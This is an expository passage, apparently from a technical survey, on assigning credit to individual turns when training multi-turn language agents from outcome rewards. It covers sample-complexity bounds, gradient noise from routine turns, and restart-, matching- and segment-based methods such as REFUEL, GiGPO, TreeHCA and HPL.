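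H⁴ also makes long conversations look harder to learn from than they are, because the maximum score grows with H while ε stays fixed. If ε is instead a share of the maximum score, H⁴ becomes H² and H³ becomes H. Going from 4 turns to 40 then multiplies the number of trajectories needed by 100 with a single label and by 10 with step rewards.

Ren and Xie extend the result to preferences by replacing the labels with Bradley–Terry verdicts on pairs of trajectories. The main term still depends on H in the same way. Verdicts cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, but the learner doesn't need it, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's score does not change which policy is best.

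However, the bound for preferences also contains a constant that depends on the judge. When one conversation is far better than another, nearly every judge picks it, and the verdict reveals little about how much better it is. Let γ be the weight that judges give to each point of difference, so that they prefer the better conversation with probability σ(γ × difference). The bound on the number of pairs then includes the factor

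$$1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma H}}{(1+e^{\gamma H})^2}$$

With γ = 1, this factor is about 114 for four turns and 44,000 for ten. Ren and Xie treat the judge as fixed and leave the factor out of their headline rate. The factor is part of an upper bound, so its true effect may be much smaller. But the theorem does not guarantee that learning from preferences is as efficient as learning from scores when conversations get longer and the judge stays equally sharp.

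### When every step has to succeed

In the chain above, every good choice helps a little, whatever the agent does elsewhere. But in many agent tasks, a good choice may not help if the agent makes a mistake at another step. For example, a program with nine correct functions and one broken one may fail its test.

Ren and Xie study this case with a similar chain. Each step has one right option, and the label is 1 only if the agent gets every step right. An agent that chooses by coin toss over ten steps gets them all right once in 1,024 attempts on average. Every other attempt gets a 0, whether it contains one mistake or ten, so each failure rules out just one of the 1,024 combinations. A label this predictable carries about 0.011 bits, so collecting ten bits takes roughly 900 trajectories.

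They prove that on some chain of this kind, after n trajectories, any learner must expect to fall short of the best policy by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right)$$

where the best policy scores 1. At H = 10, a learner with 256 trajectories can still expect to fall short by at least 1/8. At H = 20, the same is true with 262,144 trajectories. But a learner that saw whether each step succeeded would need only one trajectory, because a wrong choice reveals that the other option is right.

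The coverage coefficient does not reveal this problem. It is still 2, because at each step the data contain the right option half the time, but the data lack trajectories with all the right options together. With additive rewards, a trajectory full of mistakes still provides evidence about turn three, because turn three shifts the total by the same amount whatever happens in the other turns. Here, turn three affects the label only if the other nine choices are right.

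Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient called κ. For two possible sets of step rewards, κ is the squared difference between them divided by the squared difference they make to the outcome. If κ is large, two very different sets of step rewards produce nearly the same labels. On the ten-step chain, κ is at least 5,120. For a restricted class of tasks, Ren and Xie show that a polynomial number of trajectories is enough if κ and a related coefficient for planning remain moderate.

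### Learning by trying things out

An agent that collects its own conversations can look for the missing evidence. Chen and colleagues prove that it can come within ε of the best policy after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

conversations, where C_cov describes how well the best imaginable dataset could cover everything that any policy might do. (They scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale Ren and Xie's result for recorded data is H²/ε², so the online bound is the larger one.)

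In each round, the algorithm chooses the most promising plan that fits the outcomes so far, then runs H conversations. In the first it follows the plan for one turn before handing over to a fixed reference policy, in the second it follows the plan for two turns, and so on. Moving the handover point helps separate one turn's credit from another's. The algorithm again needs about H times as many conversations as a comparable one that is given the reward for every turn. The result is the same with Bradley–Terry verdicts instead of scores, apart from a constant that depends on the judge. For predictable environments, Chen and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm that needs no separate model of the rewards.

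They also construct a two-step problem in which the lack of step rewards is disastrous. The agent picks a direction a in a d-dimensional space from a long list, and one direction on the list, v, is the target. Its choice determines the rewards at both steps:

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(1 + \langle a,v\rangle + \text{bonus}\big), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big)$$

Here ⟨a, v⟩ is higher the closer a is to the target, and the bonus is zero unless the agent picks the target exactly. An agent that sees r₂ can tell whether it is getting closer, so it finds a nearly optimal direction after a number of attempts that grows as d². But closeness cancels in the total, which is ⅔ plus a third of the bonus. Every wrong direction gets the same total, so an agent that sees only the total has to try the directions one by one. The number of directions can grow exponentially with d.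 In the version that Chen and colleagues use for their proof, a list in 100 dimensions can hold more than 600 million directions.

More varied trajectories would not help, because one choice fixes both rewards and the agent never observes them separately. This does not contradict the positive result, because no dataset of reasonable size can cover so many directions, so C_cov is as large as the list.

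Rewards that cancel exactly are contrived, but near-cancellation is easy to imagine. For example, a rash promise might please a customer at turn three and disappoint her about as much later, so a score for the whole conversation may barely reflect either effect.

### What a capable model faces

The worst cases above assume that the agent starts out tossing coins. A language model has read a great deal about refunds and computer programs before its first attempt, and it makes most routine choices correctly. When every step has to succeed, this makes an enormous difference to how often it sees a success:

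| Chance of getting each step right | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

With GRPO and groups of eight, an agent that succeeds 0.1% of the time would get no training signal from 99% of its groups. At a success rate of 35%, only about 3% of groups give no signal. So the exponential barrier is not a practical problem for a model that already succeeds fairly often, but it becomes one again when the task gets longer. A model that is 90% reliable at each step does about as badly over 100 necessary steps as the theorem suggests.

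Ren and Xie's chains also differ from conversations in their state, which is only the step number. A language model's state is the whole conversation so far, which only one series of choices can produce, so the coverage ratios of the separate turns multiply. Over ten two-way choices, the coefficient is 1,024 for a model that chooses at random, even when the rewards add up, but only 2.9 for a model that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time. The polynomial results are therefore relevant to language agents only if the starting model is capable.

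The positive theorems also assume that the learner's candidate reward and value functions include close approximations of the true ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their main algorithm requires a computationally inefficient search. These results describe how much information the outcomes contain, not how much of it a practical method will extract. Jia and colleagues argue that if process supervision does better in practice, the reason is probably weak algorithms rather than missing information. That is a fair reading when the score is a sum over turns, but not for every kind of outcome, as the all-or-nothing chain shows. Jia and colleagues also prove that, given a verifier or the ability to run continuations, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. This is one reason researchers try to learn turn-level credit from outcomes instead of paying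 people to label each step.

### How routine turns add noise

GRPO does not estimate rewards for single steps and relies on averaging over many trajectories to determine which steps deserve credit. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault work out how much noise this causes.

They divide turns into critical and routine ones. A turn is routine if the final result has the same distribution whichever option the agent takes. With rewards of 0 or 1, this means that every option leaves the same chance of success. For a coding agent, choosing which file to patch is critical, but choosing whether to then run the whole test suite or only the failing test is usually routine. The decision density, ρ, is the average number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

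At a routine turn, the agent takes option y with probability π(y), and GRPO's update for that turn is the trajectory's advantage times ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely. The option has no effect on the result, so the average advantage is the same number c for every option. The expected update is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,c\,\nabla \log \pi(y) \;=\; c\sum_y \nabla \pi(y) \;=\; c\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

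because π∇ log π equals ∇π, and the probabilities always add up to one.

But the update from any single conversation is not zero. If the shop's agent greets some customers formally and others casually, training makes each greeting more or less likely depending on the conversation's result, even though the greeting didn't affect that result.

Such pushes come from every routine turn, and their variances add up. With N routine turns the variance grows in proportion to N, and the typical size of the noise in proportion to √N. The signal stays the same, because it comes only from the critical turns. A perfect critic would give each routine turn an advantage of exactly zero, so those turns would add no noise at all. If the number of critical turns is fixed, this gives

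$$\frac{\text{signal-to-noise with turn-level credit}}{\text{signal-to-noise with trajectory-level credit}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

If 4 turns in 100 are decisive, ρ is 0.04, and perfect turn-level credit has about five times the signal-to-noise ratio of one verdict per conversation, up to a constant that depends on the task. Averaging over n conversations improves the ratio by √n, so training on one verdict per conversation would take about 25 times as many conversations per update to close a fivefold gap.

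Pernot and Retault regard the law as an upper limit for real tasks. Few turns are perfectly routine, and a turn that matters slightly adds some noise even with a perfect critic. A routine turn also adds no noise if the agent always does the same thing there, and language models tend to become more predictable late in training.

### A test with doors

To test the law, Pernot and Retault built a game in which they could set the decision density exactly. The player, a network of about 30,000 parameters, makes four critical choices, each between four doors, only one of which is right. Between critical choices, it takes up to 50 routine turns, picking one of four equivalent paths on each. At the end it receives a score, which is the share of doors it got right.

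Before any training, perfect turn-level credit gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times as high as trajectory-level credit did when there were no routine turns, and 17.4 times as high when there were 50 per door. The advantage grew by a factor of 7.6, close to the predicted √51, or about 7.1. Across all the densities tested, the fitted exponent was −0.508, compared with the theoretical prediction of −0.5.

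The effect on training was much smaller. Without routine turns, both methods needed about 77 updates to reach an average score of 0.9. With 50 routine turns per door, trajectory-level training needed 225 updates, roughly twice the 102 that turn-level training needed. These counts leave out the extra computation that turn-level training used to estimate the value of every state it visited. It ran eight fresh continuations from each state, or more than 1,600 for one game of 204 turns.

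The experiment also cannot support one of Pernot and Retault's main conclusions, that density matters and length alone does not. Every game had four critical turns, so a lower density always meant a longer game. Trajectory-level credit was noisier even with no routine turns, probably because a player who picks the right door at one critical turn gets blamed for mistakes at the other three. By that reasoning, a long task in which every turn matters could also be hard for GRPO. Testing this would require long games with many critical doors. Pernot and Retault also have not tested language-model agents, whose typical decision density is unknown.

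A real critic makes errors, which bring noise back to the routine turns. If these errors are random and have variance σ² per turn, measured by their effect on the gradient, the advantage of turn-level credit becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}}$$

With ρ at 0.04 and ignoring the constant, the fivefold advantage falls to 3.5 when σ² is also 0.04 and to 1.9 when σ² is 0.25. With σ² at 0.25, the advantage cannot exceed 2 even if critical turns are extremely rare. A critic is therefore most useful in long tasks with few critical turns, but it also has to be most accurate there. The formula covers only random errors. A critic that consistently overrates rash promises would push the policy in the wrong direction, and averaging would not correct the error.

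### Long failures can count more than short successes

When developers split each trajectory into one training example per turn, a conversation with many routine turns can also get too much weight compared with others. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* describes two attempts at the same household task in ALFWorld, a success after 14 turns and a failure after 50. Each has a single outcome, but the failure receives 79.5% of the weight when the loss is averaged over tokens.

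Implementations that copy the outcome onto each turn can also distort the group average. In this pair, the average over turns is 14/64, or 0.22, while the true success rate is 0.5. The two distortions partly offset each other. Before GRPO rescales them, the advantages are +0.78 on each of the 14 turns of the successful conversation and −0.22 on each of the 50 turns of the failed one, so each side totals about 11 in magnitude. If a developer corrects only the average, the totals become 7 for the success and 25 for the failure, and the update mostly discourages what the agent did in the failed conversation. This may explain why correcting only the average cut a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 73.4% to 38.3%.

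Also giving each trajectory equal weight raised it to 82.8%, and improved a 3-billion-parameter agent from 74.2% to 81.2%. On WebShop, where successes and failures have similar lengths, the smaller agent improved from 65.6% to 70.3%, but the larger one fell from 64.8% to 57.0%. These figures come from single training runs, so the WebShop differences may be chance. The ALFWorld gains are more convincing because both models improved and failures there were much longer than successes.

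### What carries over to trajectory-level DPO

Ren and Xie's guarantee for preferences applies to OPAC, not to DPO, but trajectory-level DPO also fits a sum of per-turn scores to the verdicts. The score of a turn is β log(π/π_ref). An update on one pair gives every turn the same factor, but fitting many varied pairs can still separate the turns' credit. For example, pairing conversations A and C shows the value of the check if both end in the same words. DPO lacks OPAC's caution about turns that the data barely cover, so only the pull of the reference policy limits how much it overrates them.

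The argument about routine turns applies fully to DPO only at the start of training. It requires that the conversations come from the agent's current policy and that the size of each conversation's update depends only on the results. Both conditions hold for the first DPO update on pairs of the agent's own conversations. Every pair's gradient is then scaled by the same factor, β/2, so the verdict affects only the direction of the update. Routine turns therefore add noise but no expected signal, as in GRPO.

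After that, the factor also depends on the agent's wording. Suppose training has accidentally made formal greetings more likely. DPO then treats pairs where the winner greets formally as better learned than pairs where the loser does, and gives them a smaller factor. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the net effect of the updates is to move the policy back towards the reference policy. So DPO can correct some of the random drift that GRPO can only average out.

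DPO usually makes several passes over a fixed set of pairs. If formal greetings happen to appear in 60 of 100 preferred conversations but only 40 of the 100 rejected ones, every pass trains the model on the same chance correlation, and only new conversations can weaken it.

The argument does not hold for pairs of expert successes and agent failures, like those in ETO, because training then consistently pushes routine turns towards the expert's style.

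## Can restarts or shorter comparisons show which turn mattered?

A developer can test whether turn h mattered by restarting the conversation from that point. The agent tries two different turns there, and the developer runs both conversations to the end and compares the results. The earlier turns are the same in both, so they cannot explain a difference in the results.

In the refund example, the two conversations could split after the agent has looked up the order. In one, the agent checks the rules (a Q-value of 0.9), and in the other it makes a rash promise (0.2), so the Q-values differ by 0.7. A single pair of endings gives a difference of +1, 0 or −1, with probabilities of 72%, 26% and 2%. These average to 0.7, so the comparison is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values.

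The estimate is also noisy. If results have a standard deviation of 0.4 after either turn, the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57. Averaging 32 pairs reduces this to 0.10. That is accurate enough to detect a difference of 0.7, but detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 128 pairs, which reduce the standard deviation to 0.05.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, give a formula that makes clear what a restart removes. They split the gap between one conversation's result R and the average result R̄ into three parts:

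$$R - \bar{R} \;=\; \underbrace{R - Q(x,y)}_{\text{later chance}} \;+\; \underbrace{Q(x,y) - V(x)}_{\text{the turn's advantage}} \;+\; \underbrace{V(x) - \bar{R}}_{\text{earlier events}}$$

Here V(x) is the result the current policy can expect from state x. Conversation B ends with a false confirmation. Its result is 0 and the average is 0.62, so the gap is −0.62. The rash promise one turn earlier accounts for −0.42 of this, and the confirmation for only −0.20. A method that uses one score per conversation assigns the full −0.62 to the confirmation. If the comparison restarts at turn four, every continuation begins from the same bad position, so the −0.42 no longer affects the comparison. Chance in later turns still does, and only averaging reduces its effect.

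### How REFUEL works

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method called REFUEL on this experiment. In each round, the current policy holds conversations with a simulated user. For each conversation, the program picks a random turn and has the policy write a second version of it, then finish the conversation from there. A reward model then scores both complete conversations.

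The derivation follows DPO's, but with a turn's Q-value in place of the reward, the current policy π_t in place of the reference policy, and 1/η in place of β:

$$Q(x,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)\right)$$

The term log Z(x) is the one that does not cancel when DPO compares whole conversations. In REFUEL, both versions of the turn start from the same state, so the term cancels even if the customer is unpredictable. What remains is a squared error:

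$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - (r - r')\right)^2$$

where r and r′ are the scores of the two finished conversations. Their difference is a noisy stand-in for the difference in Q-values. The noise does no systematic harm, because the prediction that minimises a squared error is the average of the targets. Only the two versions of the chosen turn enter the brackets. The turns after them affect the scores, but this update does not reward or punish them.

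For the shop's agent, a difference of 0.7 with η = 2 multiplies the odds of checking rather than promising by e^1.4, or about 4, so the agent would check 86% of the time instead of 60%. Learning this takes many restarts because the agent writes both versions itself. At turn three, only 48% of pairs would compare a check with a promise, and the rest would compare two checks or two promises.

REFUEL needs scores, not just preferences, because its training target is the size of the difference between two scores. A developer who has only whole-conversation preferences must first fit a reward model to them, and any mistakes in that model carry over into the targets.

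Gao and colleagues prove that after T rounds, at least one of the policies comes close to any rival π* that the training conversations cover:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; O\!\left(H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}} \;+\; H\sqrt{C_x\,C_y\,\epsilon}\right)$$

J is the expected score of a conversation, and ε is the average squared error in the fitted differences. C_x and C_y are coverage coefficients for states and turns, measured on the agent's own conversations. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term, but the second shrinks only if the model fits the differences better. The guarantee is vacuous if the agent never takes a turn that the rival relies on, because a restart can compare only turns that the agent sometimes takes.

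The theorem also assumes a first policy that picks its turns uniformly at random, whereas the experiments started from a trained chatbot and ran for two rounds. Its more practical implication is that REFUEL only has to learn the difference between the scores that two possible turns lead to. If both lead to a score of 1, a critic has to learn the 1, but REFUEL only has to learn that the difference is 0. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, REFUEL therefore works under weaker conditions than an older method that estimates the Q-values.

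### An 8B model against a 70B model

In the main experiment, the agent was Llama 3 8B and the opening requests came from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. Llama 3.1 70B played the user, reading the dialogue so far and writing the next question. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored conversations of one to five turns. For the test, GPT-4 compared 500 of the trained agent's conversations with those of the original 8B model. The table shows each model's win rate in percent.

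| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL 8B, round one | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL 8B, round two | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The small REFUEL model did better than the large one at turns four and five but worse on average. Its lead at those later turns is uncertain because each win rate, based on 500 conversations, has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the two models were never compared directly. The trend is more convincing than any single win rate, because the large model's advantage over the original 8B model shrank as conversations went on, while the small model's grew.

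Gao and colleagues observe that the REFUEL agent builds on its earlier answers, while agents trained by other methods tend to restart the calculation at every turn. In their example, however, the REFUEL agent converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm. The reward model and GPT-4 judged the general quality of the dialogue, and neither compared the answers with a correct solution.

### Two changes at once

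REFUEL differs from ordinary preference training both in how it assigns credit and in where the openings come from. Developers often take a recorded conversation, treat everything before the last turn as fixed, and train the model on the last turn. The model then learns to continue conversations that another agent began. Suppose the shop's records all come from an agent that asks for the order number first. A new agent that first asks what is wrong with the kettle may get a long complaint, and training on those records won't have prepared it to respond. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

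To separate the two changes, Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with versions of REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same squared error. The figures are win rates averaged over the five turns.

| What training compares | Recorded openings | The agent's own openings |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the last turn | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Two versions of any turn, judged by the finished conversation | 54.2 | 56.3 (REFUEL, round one) |

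With REBEL, using on-policy openings (ones the agent produced itself) and looking ahead each added 2.7 points alone, and together they added 4.8. With DPO, on-policy openings added 2.0 points and looking ahead added 1.1. On-policy openings therefore accounted for at least half of the combined gain, and they would help even if the method made no attempt to identify which turn mattered.

But the comparison of openings is confounded by conversation length. In the data with recorded openings, 54% of the dialogues had one turn and only 3% had five, whereas the data with the agent's own openings had equal shares of each length. Agents trained on their own openings therefore had much more practice at long conversations. This difference could explain the results by turn. With last-turn training, switching to the agent's own openings raised REBEL's win rate at turn five from 48.4 to 57.8 but lowered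 it at turn one from 60.0 to 55.2. A fairer test would use the same mix of lengths in both datasets.

A second set of experiments used questions that people had asked in recorded dialogues, so the agent's replies could not change what the user said next. On UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, against 73.4% for last-turn training with the agent's own openings. Last-turn training on recorded openings won 70.4%, but training that looked ahead from recorded openings won only 34.4%, far worse than the untrained model. Gao and colleagues do not explain this low score. A similar baseline had also lost to MTPO, so it seems risky to look ahead from positions that the agent would not have reached.

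### Matching moments in existing conversations

Restarts require extra conversations, but GRPO already runs the same task several times, and some of those runs pass through the same state. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), from 2025, compares the steps taken from these shared states. According to *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026), it groups all the steps that start from an identical state, whichever run they belong to, and measures each step's later result against the group's average. It then adds this step-level advantage to GRPO's usual one.

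Three of the four kettle conversations ended well and one ended badly. The advantages given here leave out GiGPO's discount on distant rewards. If all four conversations looked up the order in the same way, they are in the same state at turn three, where the three checks get +0.58 and the promise gets −1.73. At turn four, the three conversations that checked the rules share a state and all end well, so their advantage is zero. The false confirmation has no match and also gets zero. This is better than blaming it for the promise, although it deserved a little of the blame. At turn one, the four requests for an order number still get +0.58 or −1.73, because they share a state but their conversations ended differently. Matching states removes the effect of earlier events on a turn's advantage, but not the effect of chance in later turns.

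*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares GiGPO with GRPO and with the paper's own method, ProxMO. The table gives success rates in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.3 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 67.2 |
| GiGPO | 85.2 | 89.5 | 62.3 | 74.8 |
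| ProxMO | 90.6 | 94.5 | 67.1 | 76.5 |

GiGPO outperforms GRPO by a large margin in every column. Some of that gain may not come from better credit assignment, because *Outcome-Mass Alignment* also improved results on ALFWorld by correcting how much each run counts.

GiGPO's weakness is that it gives no step-level credit to steps without a match. On ALFWorld, where agents walk around a small set of simulated rooms, 36% of steps had no match early in training and 30% still had none later. Exact matches are probably much rarer in open conversation, where neither the agent nor the customer repeats the same words.

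ProxMO therefore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It describes each state by the words in it, giving more weight to unusual words, and compares a turn with the same-numbered turn in every other run of the task. The baseline for run i is

$$B_i = \sum_j w_{ij} R_j, \qquad w_{ij} \propto e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/0.1}$$

where R_j is the discounted result of run j from that turn onwards. The turn's advantage is its own result minus this baseline. The extra computation adds about 1% to training time.

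As written, the formula includes the turn's own result in the average, with a similarity of 1. In a group of eight where the other seven states have a similarity of 0.9, that result makes up 28% of the turn's baseline. If their similarity is 0.5, its share rises to 95% and the advantage nearly vanishes. An unusual state therefore still gets almost no step-level signal, much as in GiGPO. Shared words can also make opposite statements look alike, so "you qualify for a refund" and "you do not qualify for a refund" are nearly identical by this measure.

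ProxMO's second component gives more weight to successes on hard tasks and less to failures on easy ones. With the published settings, it changes an advantage by at most 2.3%. Fang and colleagues report that removing it hurt performance in every category of ALFWorld task. So small an adjustment seems unlikely to have that effect, and variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

A restart copies the whole conversation so far, but GiGPO can match two visits to the same room by agents that did different things beforehand. If those earlier actions affect what is left to do, the two visits are not equally promising, and the comparison is biased.

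Cheng and colleagues go further and combine all the runs into one map, with a point for each distinct state and an arrow for each step. A step earns credit for leading closer to a successful ending along any route on the map, so a step in a failed run can earn credit if another run succeeded from the state it led to. Such steps seem to be common. In early training on ALFWorld, 22.0% of the steps in failed runs made progress towards the goal, while 65.3% of the steps in successful runs made none.

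The map is less suitable for conversations with people. It measures distance by the shortest route that any run found, and Cheng and colleagues prove that it ranks actions correctly when the environment is predictable. In a conversation with a customer, the shortest route may be short only because the customer was in a good mood.

### Choosing where to branch

REFUEL restarts at random turns, most of which hardly matter. If only 4 turns in 100 are critical, about 96 restarts in 100 will compare routine ones. To avoid this, some methods choose where to restart. AT²PO, from 2026, branches where the agent is least certain what to do, but an agent can be uncertain between two equally good options or confident about a bad one.

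Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, look for turns that seem to have done damage. They train agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and they know the correct answer to every training question. Before and after each turn, they calculate how probable the model finds that answer:

$$\delta = \ell(\text{history after the turn}) - \ell(\text{history before the turn})$$

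where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A negative δ means that the turn made the correct answer less likely, perhaps because the search returned a misleading passage. TreeHCA goes back to the point before the turns with the lowest scores, samples several alternatives, carries out their searches and scores them too. It then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^δ, and finishes only that one. The original continuation stays in the data for comparison.

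Favoring promising alternatives makes the starting point look better than it is. Suppose two alternatives would lead to average results of 0.8 and 0.4, and the method picks the better one 75% of the time. The results then average 0.7, although an agent that chose each equally often would average 0.6. Dividing each result by twice its chance of selection turns 0.8 into 0.53 and 0.4 into 0.80, which brings the expected average back to 0.6. TreeHCA uses a version of this correction that gives lower weights to branches with higher scores. The correction is not guaranteed to be exact for the full method, which also rescales the weights and deliberately returns to turns with poor scores.

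On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 44.9% of questions correctly when trained with TreeHCA and 43.3% when trained with GiGPO. On questions that require several searches, Qwen3 4B scored 48.5% with TreeHCA, 47.6% with AT²PO and 46.0% with GRPO. Qwen3 8B scored 50.3% with TreeHCA, 48.4% with AT²PO and 48.0% with GRPO. Training with TreeHCA took 9% to 11% longer than with AT²PO.

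Mukherjee and colleagues also varied the choice of branching point and the credit rule separately, using Qwen3 4B on HotpotQA, one of the harder benchmarks.

| Where the method branches | Credit rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ | TreeHCA | 51.8% |
| Greatest uncertainty | TreeHCA | 51.2% |
| Random turns | TreeHCA | 49.0% |
| Greatest uncertainty | AT²PO | 50.8% |
| Lowest δ | AT²PO | 49.6% |
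| No branching | One score per run | 47.5% |

Each row comes from a single training run. Over three runs of the full method, HotpotQA scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, larger than most of the gaps in the table. Branching plausibly helps, but there is little evidence that δ is better than uncertainty for choosing where to branch. The score also requires a reference answer, which is hard to supply for a polite and honest conversation about a kettle because no single wording is correct.

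A restart measures how valuable a turn is when the current agent finishes the conversation, so a good turn can look useless if that agent usually fails to build on it. RTPO, by Li, Cao and colleagues, therefore trains the last turn first, keeps it fixed, and works backwards, running fresh continuations from the same state at each turn. They report improvements of 21.5% over methods that assign credit to whole trajectories and 10.8% over methods that assign it to turns.

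This ordering can also change which turns look bad. Once the shop's agent has learned to use its final message to take back every rash promise, the customer always leaves with a correct answer. If conversations are judged by that answer, a rash promise at turn three no longer lowers the result, so training at that turn does not discourage it.

### How long should the compared stretch be?

A comparison can cover more than one turn after the split. Suppose conversations A and B differ at both turns three and four, where one checks and explains correctly while the other promises and confirms. Their results then differ by 1.0 instead of 0.7. Larger differences take far fewer pairs to detect. With the noise assumed earlier, an effect of 0.1 takes about 128 pairs, while a combined effect of 0.3 over three turns takes about 14. But all three turns then share the credit.

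Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL) uses several lengths at once. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, begin with expert runs by GPT-4o and an agent that has learned to imitate them. They add up three DPO losses, along with the imitation loss:

- The trajectory loss compares a whole expert run with a worse run by the agent, as ETO does.
- The step loss restarts the agent at a point in the expert's run and compares everything the agent does from there with everything the expert did. It comes from an earlier method called IPR.
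- The segment loss also starts from a shared point but compares only the next few actions, with the same number on each side.

The estimate of a segment's quality is the average result of five attempts by the agent to finish the task from where the segment ends. With only five attempts, this estimate is noisy. If the standard deviation is 0.4 per attempt, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.25. When one segment is better than another by 0.1, the estimates will then rank the pair wrongly about 35% of the time.

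The next table gives average scores over ALFWorld, WebShop and a database-query benchmark called InterCode-SQL, using Qwen2.5 and three training runs for each method.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO (whole runs) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR (from a chosen step onwards) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, three equal segments per run | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| HPL, cuts where the agent is uncertain | 57.0 | 66.9 |
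| HPL, GPT-4o chooses the segments | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Comparing single steps instead of whole runs made almost no difference. The step loss still applies to every action after the split, so the decisive action again shares credit with all the later ones. HPL did better than both, mostly because of ALFWorld. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the best 7B version scored 84.1 against 78.1 for IPR, while on InterCode-SQL its success rate was 68.5 against 67.2. Dividing runs into segments seems to matter more than where the cuts fall. With the larger model, segments chosen by GPT-4o beat cuts at uncertain moments by only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

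Gao, Sun and colleagues removed the losses one at a time from the 7B agent. Removing the segment loss hurt performance most on every benchmark, but the trajectory and step losses also contributed, so the experiment does not suggest that comparing segments can replace comparing whole runs.

HPL also orders its segments by difficulty, starting with short ones where the expert was clearly better and moving to longer ones where the gap was smaller. Without this ordering, the 7B agent's average fell from 67.8 to 65.3 in a separate set of runs, a drop equal to more than half of HPL's lead over IPR. To isolate the effect of segment length, a comparison would have to order the other methods' training data by difficulty too.

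The team's theoretical argument for segments does not settle the matter. They prove that comparing segments of k steps lowers the variance of the loss at the price of a small bias, provided that k is at least

$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards, R_max is the largest possible reward and ε is the bias one is willing to accept. With β = 0.3, as in the experiments, a maximum reward of 1 and an accepted bias of 0.1, a discount of 0.9 requires segments of 39 steps. The longest runs the team allowed on ALFWorld had 30. They say that γ should be close to 1 for these benchmarks, and at 0.99 the formula asks for 637 steps. The segments that worked in practice were only a few steps long, so the theorem does not explain their success.

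Comparing runs from a shared starting point has the clearest advantage when one action decides the outcome, as in Lee and colleagues' household-robot experiment. But on WebShop, Song and colleagues' single-action version of ETO did worse than comparing whole runs. The result of one continuation is a very noisy measure of how good an action was, so a short comparison is useful only if it is based on enough continuations.

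### What a restart requires

The compute needed for those continuations grows quickly. Restarting once at a random turn, as REFUEL does, adds about half a conversation. Running eight fresh continuations from every turn of a 50-turn task means generating 10,200 turns. For a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, ETO's data took about 30,000 model calls and just over an hour to generate, while IPR's step comparisons took about 750,000 calls and six hours. HPL uses both kinds of data plus its own segments, which took roughly 200,000 more calls, bringing its total to about a million.

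According to Gao, Sun and colleagues, that time went mainly into resetting the environment and bringing it back to the right state, rather than into running the language model. Restoring an earlier state is possible in a simulated kitchen, where the program can replay the same actions. An agent that has already sent an email or paid out a refund cannot undo it for a second attempt, so it has to practise on a copy of the system.

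Gao, Zhan and colleagues call restarts trivially easy for text, because the program only has to feed the partial conversation back to the model. This holds for their simulated user, which had no goal or mood of its own and only continued the transcript. If a simulated customer has private instructions, the program has to save those too. Otherwise a patient customer may become hostile after the restart, and the two endings will differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's turn.

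Developers cannot restart a conversation with a real customer from an earlier turn, because she remembers the agent's first answer and may have bought a different kettle before it tries another. They can restart with a simulated version of her, whose reactions may be wrong, or search their records for other customers who reached a similar point. If neither is good enough, they have to estimate how much each turn contributed to the outcome from conversations that happened only once.

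## Can a model divide one verdict among the turns?

A developer who cannot restart a conversation can train a model to estimate how much each turn contributed to the final result. Nobody labels the turns, so the model has to learn from the final results, sometimes with help from a correct answer that the agent never sees.

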